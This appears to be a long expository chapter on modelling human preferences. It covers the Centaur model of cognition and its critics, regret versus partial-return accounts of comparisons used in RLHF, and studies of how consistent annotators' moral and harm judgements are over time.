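Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They also turned the classic theories into neural networks with a restricted structure. In expected utility theory, for instance, a gamble's value is the sum of each payoff's utility multiplied by its probability. They kept this formula and let a network learn the utility of each amount of money. For prospect theory, a network also learned how people distort probabilities. An unrestricted network received the features of both gambles and could combine them in any way.

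When trained on all the data, the unrestricted network predicted choices better than every existing theory. But a model that combined the classic theories predicted equally well and needed far less data to reach high accuracy. Accuracy on the full dataset therefore gave no reason to prefer either model as a description of how people decide.

The experiment provided evidence against simpler accounts. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) note that the network found regularities that none of the 21 existing theories had captured, including signs that the value people assign to an option depends on its context. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this dependence because it gives each option one fixed utility. A theory must be missing something if a flexible model predicts much better than it does, but a theory that predicts equally well is not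 thereby shown to be right.

### Centaur

The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. A typical transcript gives the instructions and then lists, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and how many points they won. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict only the participants' responses.

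The researchers reserved a tenth of the participants for testing, then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data. In one, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of a familiar task. In another, people chose among three options instead of the two in a similar task. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The table gives the average loss, calculated as it is for a reward model. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only within a row.

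| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, Centaur's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty also helped predict how long people took to respond, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did.

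Binz and colleagues conclude that a single model can capture human behaviour across many domains. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and a tool for developing one. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do so many kinds of task just as a human subject would (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*).

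The tests on new experiments are stronger evidence than the test on new participants, because a model that does well with new people on the same tasks may not do well on other tasks. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, and even one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. In that test, all 14 beat the best model that had not been trained on Psych-101. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 did.

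### Removing parts of the experiment

Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, and people often repeat or alternate their responses. A model could predict choices from these habits alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform the specialised models even when its input contained no task description, and that it did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

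Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four after they removed the instructions, and again after they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. When they left only the past key presses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

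The tests better support a weaker conclusion. With the instructions removed, a model could still work out much of the task from the record of what participants saw and won. The instruction to output J conflicted with a record of people pressing other keys, so ignoring it was consistent with predicting those people well. Centaur also predicted better with the original text in every comparison, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

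Oh and Gobet ran a finer test of their own models on about 30 experiments. They kept the participants' choices and the layout of the text, but replaced the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of the models' gain from training and pushed their performance below chance. Changing the order of the trials made a difference only where each trial depended on earlier responses.

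These results are hard to explain if the models used only the sequence of choices. The 75.7 per cent probably overstates how much they relied on the missing details, because a model that only lacked information should fall no lower than chance. Unfamiliar text may account for the rest of the drop. The models were much smaller than Centaur, so the results are evidence about the training method more than about Centaur.

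Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they did not respond. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

### Predicting choices and producing them

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which the first of two options is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swap after 50 trials. A person might pick the first option for 55 trials, notice the change and pick the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of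 the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch options if it did the task itself.

The researchers had Centaur play the task by feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama, but switched less reliably when playing, and in some runs never switched. In this part of the study, the choices to be predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people.

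A second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned similar rewards (an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people). The studies measured different things, and similar totals can come from different patterns across trials. On a card-sorting task outside Psych-101, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting and producing behaviour.

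Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur shares basic human limits in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Bowers told *Science* that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven (quoted in ArnoldIT, *The human mind in software it is alive*, 2025). It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. These results would matter little to someone who wants predictions for ordinary experiments, but they count against treating Centaur as a model of memory or attention.

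### Prediction without a mechanism

Bowers and colleagues also argue that, even if Centaur passed all these tests, it would not explain how people decide. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall the longer they go unused. Orr and colleagues argue that a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it appeared in the data. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur predicted human strategies in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur learned something specific to people, but the same network might also have learned the artificial player's strategy if trained on it.

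In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 experiments, reading the start of a story about a participant and predicting how it continues. Their objection depends on defining a task partly by the procedure used to perform it, so that a model with one procedure performs only one task, however many experiments it predicts. The objection is therefore about what Centaur explains, not how accurately it predicts.

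Other models can match some of Centaur's results. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks but no training on Psych-101. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without task-specific training matched brain scans about as closely as Centaur did. If systems with different training can fit the data equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that any of them works as people do.

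Oh and Gobet accept that such models are not theories of cognition. They propose using them to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could achieve given how inconsistent people are. In the heart-allocation survey, for example, a low ceiling would mean that no model could predict choices much better than the weighted sum does. The estimate would be trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, and Oh and Gobet regard this as the method's main limitation.

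An accurate model can also help researchers find where a simpler one goes wrong. In the preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit better than the three in the original study, but its misfit score was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. Averaging the two parts of the rule, instead of using the second only for ties, reduced the misfit to 71.7.

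Binz and colleagues took this as evidence that people combine heuristics rather than follow a weighted sum, but choices between products cannot show which description is right. The model represents each heuristic as a weighted sum, and the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. An even mix gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Someone who gave the experts those weights would make each choice with the same probability as someone who mixed the heuristics.

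## Testing two accounts of how people compare behaviour

Researchers have tested two explicit rules against each other on a kind of comparison used to train robots and game-playing agents. A person watches two short clips of an agent acting, such as a van driving along a few streets, and says which is better. The system infers a reward function from many such answers, then trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible.

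The standard account is that people compare clips by adding up the reward within each one, a sum called the partial return. *SP3O* (2026) describes this account as the assumption behind most existing work. The rival account is that people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

### Partial return and regret

Both accounts use the logistic function σ from the Bradley-Terry model:

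partial return: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Calculating regret requires the value of a position, which is the most reward an agent could still collect from there. If nothing in the task is random:

regret = value of the start − (reward in the clip + value of the end)

Suppose every step costs 1 and the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. The agent is five steps from the goal, so its position has a value of −5. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes three steps away:

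| | Three steps towards | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the end | −2 | −8 |
| Regret | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 | −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6 |

If people compare the clips by partial return, they should split evenly between them. If they compare them by regret, about 99.8 per cent should choose the clip that approaches the goal.

The accounts also differ when a task involves chance. Regret depends on how good an action is on average, whatever happened this time. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but it also has some regret because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

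The regret account assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. Other accounts assume less. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people add the reward in the clip to their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. Someone who wrongly believes that a road is a dead end might reject a clip in which the van turns down it, even though they want the van to arrive. A model that allows for such mistakes can separate the person's goals from their beliefs. *SP3O* assumes only that people can see where the behaviour in the clip is leading.

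### The delivery task

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested partial return against regret using a task in which a van moves around a 10 by 10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the task. It loses 1 for each move, or 2 on brick. Some cells contain a coin that adds 1 or a roadblock that subtracts 1.

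The researchers taught participants these rewards as dollar amounts and had them drive the van. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each up to three moves long. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They had to fit only one number per account, which sets how consistently people choose the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret. They deliberately included many pairs for which the two accounts predict different choices.

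The study recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk. It excluded 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the task and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 choices. Because of these exclusions, the results describe people who understood the rewards.

Regret fit people's choices better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was 0.56 under regret and 0.54 under partial return, so the advantage was modest and neither account predicted individual choices well. When pairs had the same difference in reward, people still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's position. This is more direct evidence against partial return, which leaves out changes in position.

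A third model, which could give any weight to the start, the reward in the clip and the end, did better than either account, with a loss of 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward in the clip, the end had a weight of 0.94 and the start 0.53, whereas the regret account gives all three the same weight. People apparently only partly allowed for where the van began, so they would somewhat favour a clip that ended near the destination even if the van had been near it all along.

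This is evidence about which information people used, but it doesn't show that they calculated regret. The researchers designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was usually hard to work out. Someone who only noticed whether the van got closer to its destination would often make the same choices as someone who compared regrets. The instructions may also have encouraged people to look ahead, since the researchers described the aim as maximising the van's financial outcome.

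### What the choices could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked how much a system could learn if people followed each account exactly and compared every possible pair of clips infinitely often. They prove that choices based on regret would reveal the best actions in every situation. The best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that nobody ranks below another are those with only best actions. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour fits any reward, because the proof assumes we already know how people turn rewards into choices.

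Choices based on partial return can fail to reveal the best actions in three ways. The simplest is when a constant is added to the reward. If the system adds 2 to the reward for every step, a reward of -1 becomes a reward of 1. The difference between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the choices fit both versions equally well. But an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step does best by never reaching the goal.

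Partial return also fails when outcomes are risky. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe action pays nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better action. If the win paid 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. A person who always chose the higher partial return would rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so their choices would not show which action is better. A person who chose by regret would prefer the gamble when the win pays 11, even if the gamble lost, and the safe action when the win pays 9, even if the gamble won. Partial return fails in this way only when choices are perfectly consistent. If people sometimes make errors, the frequency of those errors can reveal how far apart two rewards are.

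The third failure arises when each clip is a single step. The choices then contain no information about how much a person discounts later rewards, and that amount can change which behaviour is best.

The problem with constants had a large effect on the results from human data. The researchers inferred a reward from people's choices under each account, computed the best driving for that reward, and scored it by the true reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible. Using the first 1,437 choices, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model −12.7. Both clips in each of those pairs contained the same number of ordinary moves, so under the partial return model the choices gave no information about whether moving cost money or earned it. The researchers then collected more choices to fix this, including pairs in which one clip ended early. With all 1,812 choices,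 both models produced nearly optimal driving. With small samples, the regret model did so more often.

### Reading regret as reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems that assume partial return work so well even if it describes people poorly. Under both accounts, the model gives each step a number, adds up the numbers in each clip, and puts the difference between the two sums through the logistic function. If people choose by regret, the numbers that best fit their choices are the regrets of the steps with the sign reversed, which is called the optimal advantage. A system that assumes partial return learns these same numbers but treats them as rewards.

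In the earlier example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An agent that treats these as rewards still goes to the goal, because every detour lowers its total reward. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, if the system learns the optimal advantage exactly, using it as a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It can also help the agent learn, because each number already reflects the later consequences of a step. In simulations, agents learned faster from it than from the true reward.

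The harm comes from errors in the learned numbers, especially in the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined. Suppose every number is 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A step forward and a step back then add up to 1, and an agent that maximises total reward will go back and forth forever. An agent that treated the numbers as advantages would take the highest-scoring step each time and still reach the goal. If the numbers are too low, the error can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

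The researchers tested this explanation on small grids, using simulated choices that followed the regret account. In 1,005 of 1,080 runs, it made no difference whether the agent treated the numbers as rewards or as advantages. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers correctly predicted the better option from whether the most profitable loop gained or lost reward. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where the reward is fixed at zero, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

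The distinction also changes how to interpret a language model's reward model. Developers usually train the language model to maximise the score of each reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. If annotators judge by partial return, this is hard to justify, because a clarifying question may help little by itself but lead to a much better answer later. If they judge by regret, the score already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so its success doesn't show which account describes annotators. The difference would matter if developers began to add up scores over a whole conversation.

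### Changing people's choices to fit the model

Designers can try to make people's choices fit the model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the same delivery task. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they tried to influence towards one of the accounts.

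In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. This was a proof of concept, since a real system would not know the true reward. In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate the total reward so far or the best final total still possible. When clips start from the same place, ranking them by the best possible final total is equivalent to ranking them by regret. Participants practised on 12 pairs with feedback before comparing 50 new ones. A follow-up trained people on the van and then tested them on a spaceship with different rewards.

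The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw either the partial return question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", or the regret question, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels with random exits, so that luck affected the outcome. One group in the follow-up saw a question intended to favour a version of regret that counts good and bad luck.

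The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each account:

| What changed | Target account | People (influenced, control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
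| | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with random tunnels | Regret, counting luck | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the four control groups without random tunnels, regret matched more choices than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result. This higher starting point also left less room to move people towards regret. Showing people the numbers and training them on the same task had clear effects for both accounts, but rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. With the random tunnels, the question intended to favour the luck-counting version instead made choices significantly more likely under ordinary regret, so a designer cannot assume a question will have its intended effect.

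Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, and participants' ratings are consistent with that explanation. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return (2.4 versus 1.2) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 versus 6.0).

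The training and question experiments were small. Their significance tests were based on the number of choices rather than the number of people, and each person made about 50 choices, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. The researchers also replaced participants who failed comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

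Getting people to follow a model's rule more closely usually led to better learned rewards. The main exception was training people in partial return, after which the learned rewards still often produced poor driving. Many of the clips that would show whether moving cost money were missing, and people can't supply information that the questions leave out, however closely they follow the rule. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons to help fill that gap.

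### Better measurement or a different judgement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. This is plausible in their experiments, because everyone had learned the same reward and the researchers could check the results against it. Training people could then count as better measurement, because it helped them report what they already knew in a form the system could interpret.

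After the lessons in the training condition, the researchers no longer asked people which path they preferred. They asked the partial return group which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group which had the highest possible final score. A participant who thought the lower-scoring path was better had no way to say so. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), participants gave an average answer of 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

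Training people in regret looks more like measuring how they already compare behaviour, since most untrained choices matched the rule and people who learned it mostly agreed with it. Training in partial return changed people's choices much more, and they accepted that rule only some of the time, so it looks more like replacing their way of comparing behaviour.

Outside the laboratory, nobody can check the learned reward against a true one. If annotators learn to judge only immediate outcomes, their choices will no longer reflect where the behaviour leads, and nobody will see this loss in the model's fit, which will have improved. The fit also stops being evidence of how people ordinarily decide, because it partly measures how well they learned the rule. One check would be to train one agent on each set of choices and ask people who had not taken part which agent behaves better. The experiments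 scored agents only by the reward that participants had been taught.

People's judgements can still be distorted if the question is left alone. "Which path do you prefer?" lets each person decide what to count, and some preferences may form only as people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. Among other things, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting choices under more than one rule and keeping them separate. For example, people asked to judge outcomes would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but would still call buying the ticket a mistake if asked to judge the decision.

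## Asking the same question again

A single answer doesn't show whether the person held a view before the question came up. One way to find out is to repeat the question later (a test-retest check) or reword it (a rewording check). If the answer changes, a model that gives each option a fixed utility has to treat the change as noise, although it may have a cause.

Repeating a question also helps show whether a split in the answers comes from differences between people or from each person's answers varying, which one round cannot show. Suppose that 100 people choose between patients A and B from the first section, and 35 choose A. Everyone could have a 35 per cent chance of choosing A each time, in which case about 55 per cent would repeat their answer if asked again. Or 35 people could always choose A and the other 65 always choose B, in which case everyone would repeat their answer.

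### Why answers change

The simplest cause of a changed answer is random error, such as a slip or a moment's distraction. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this error and predicts that answers will change more often when two options have nearly equal utility.

A second cause is that people often work out what they prefer while answering, as Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference*. The question then affects the preference by bringing some considerations to mind and not others, as in preference reversals. With one pair of bets in a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price for the long shot.

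Slovic also describes a study of two road safety programmes, in which 67 per cent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. People who choose can rely on a simple reason, such as saving more lives, while people who fill in a figure have to weigh lives against money. If researchers only repeated the choice, people would probably think of the same reason and look consistent, so researchers have to ask in another form to detect how the question affects the answer.

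People may also answer a question without having an opinion on it, and researchers call this lack of opinion a non-attitude. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied a panel of American voters who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers matched so poorly over time that he thought many of them were choosing almost at random. Achen (1975) disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributing nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and response categories.

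Two answers from each person cannot settle such a dispute, because they cannot distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman, 1992). More answers can help, because someone who has changed their mind should keep giving the new answer, while someone who answers at random will go back and forth.

People may read the same criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each might give the same answers every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. To detect it, researchers would have to interview the annotators or compare how different groups respond to several related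 questions.

| Cause | If researchers repeat the question | If they ask it in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary around a favourite, mostly in close cases | Similar variation |
| Change of mind | Answers switch and stay switched | The new view appears in both forms |
| Constructed preference | Answers may stay the same, or vary with what comes to mind | Answers tend to shift in a particular direction |
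| Non-attitude | Answers vary with no clear favourite | Answers vary or follow the wording |
| Different reading of a criterion | Each person's answers stay the same | Answers stay the same unless the new wording settles the meaning |

### Repeated kidney comparisons

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons were repeated in every session, appearing once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated comparisons. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed answers from the 19 and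 52 who answered at least half the questions. Other researchers have since used these answers to test models with built-in decision rules.

Three of the six comparisons had an obvious answer and three were meant to divide opinion. In the second study, people departed from their more frequent answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the obvious comparisons and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the others, compared with 5 to 10 per cent on the latter in the first study. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

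A person who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent on this measure, because it counts whichever answer comes up more often. On each difficult comparison, three or four people scored below 60 per cent. Having no preference could explain their answers, but not most participants' answers.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. On the difficult comparisons, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. In one case they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Accidental choices were probably rare, since people had to confirm every choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since the patients differed on all five features in one of the obvious comparisons as well as in all three difficult ones.

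The closeness of the decision was the best predictor of whether someone would change their answer. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and found that people changed more often when the two patients had similar utilities. Across the difficult comparisons, the correlation between the gap in utility and stability was 0.54. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, which means that much of the instability is compatible with fixed utilities and noise. It is also compatible with indifference, in which case someone could pick different patients on different days without changing how they decide.

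A weakness of this correlation is that the weights were fitted partly to the repeated comparisons. If a person kept switching their answer to one of these comparisons, the fitting would pull the two patients' utilities together, whatever the reason for the switching. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by estimating each person's weights from other comparisons, and it also found that people changed their answers more often in close cases. This is a problem for designers, because close cases also reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two patients.

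### Change over time

The stability score does not depend on the order of the answers. Five choices of A followed by five of B score 50 per cent, and so do ten alternating choices, although only the first pattern suggests a change of mind. To look for changes over time, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people.

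Some of this disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating a chooser who always went through the features in the same order and stopped at the first difference. Models of this chooser agreed on 89 per cent of pairs. The researchers conclude that the real participants may have changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. But the simulated chooser never made a random error, so a person with fixed weights and some noise might also produce 80 per cent agreement.

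Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Those whose fitted models spread weight over more features changed their answers more often.

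The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their session models. People with stable answers tended to concentrate on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or discovering what mattered most to them. A designer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness but learn from one caused by discovery, and the choices look the same either way. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept changing the weights they gave to features, which could mean that they considered each case carefully or that they answered carelessly.

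Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural version of the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also became more common as time passed after training, with a clear trend in three of four tests. Keswani and colleagues regard the lack of reasons in choice data as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. Asking for reasons is also complicated, because people sometimes change their minds while explaining a choice to an interviewer.

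### Ratings of prompts and answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM's ratings of language models' answers and in a second dataset, PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

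Many of these differences could be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, and people may have had good reasons to rate the others differently. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged only three pairs to be equivalent and considered one prompt more harmful in each of the other four. In 106 observations, people rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, and the researchers counted these ratings as consistent in their closer analysis.

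The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. In these pairs, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores from everyone who rated both requests were 80 and 65. Random error would tend to cancel out, so the wording apparently pushed ratings in one direction. For a pair of harmless questions about executives' education, only 5 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and seven pairs are too few to show how sensitive people are to wording in general.

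The PRISM researchers examined 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as misreading, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

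The researchers based these labels on their own judgements about the content as well as on the ratings. They could not think of a plausible preference about a greeting, so they counted all unstable ratings of greeting exchanges as non-attitudes. But the person might have found the reply adequate every time, rating it 50 one day because it was ordinary and 100 another day because it had no faults. The 44 cases include only answers already found to be inconsistent, so they do not show what share of all annotations are non-attitudes.

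### Excluding inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects group judgements of harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they divided the spread of ratings within a theme by the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. The less consistent people, whose ratios were above the median, rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the rest. Excluding them reversed the majority judgement for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

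This measure doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. Someone who rates a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 varies widely within that theme, but may give exactly the same ratings a week later. Changing the group of judges can also change some close decisions, even if the remaining judges are no more reliable. In simulations, panels of five drawn only from people with lower ratios changed the majority for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from people with higher ratios changed it for 11.

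The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering benefits reward models. They also did not find an easy way to screen people in advance, since age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the variation in the ratio.

Checking for inconsistency doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the first answer is harder to remember. In a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

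### A small retest of comparisons

Ratings can change without affecting a reward model trained on comparisons. If one answer's score falls from 90 to 70 and the other's stays at 40, the first is still preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) studied whether people prefer a language model's answers when it can use personal information about them, and included a retest of the comparisons themselves. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

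Retests can also help estimate the noise ceiling on a model's accuracy. If a person picks their favourite with probability p each time, two choices will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 74 per cent implies that p is about 0.85, so a model that always predicted the favourite would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of choices in a test limited to the clearer preferences. The model therefore seems to have had room to improve, although ten participants give only a rough estimate. The formula also ignores the option to call the answers "about the same", which would count as a change if someone chose it the second time.

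### Can a richer model absorb the changes?

Developers could respond to inconsistency by modelling noise better, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is or how difficult each pair is. Someone who chooses one answer in 75 per cent of contexts would then count as weakly preferring it, by 1.1 in Bradley-Terry utility, and training on that preference would be sensible.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences. They object that such models do not separate a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording or order that the reward model should not learn. These cases also need different responses. They would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and correct the task or screen annotators when people misread it. They add that standard noise models handle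 errors that lean in one direction poorly, and cite the more lenient ratings from annotators they classed as inconsistent. Given how they measured inconsistency, the reactor prompts are better evidence for this point.

A richer model can work when researchers know the cause and have varied it. The Netflix study added a term for placement to separate its effect from taste, and a reward model could include a similar term for wording or position. To estimate that term, developers would need answers to the same question in more than one form, so they would have to run the check anyway.

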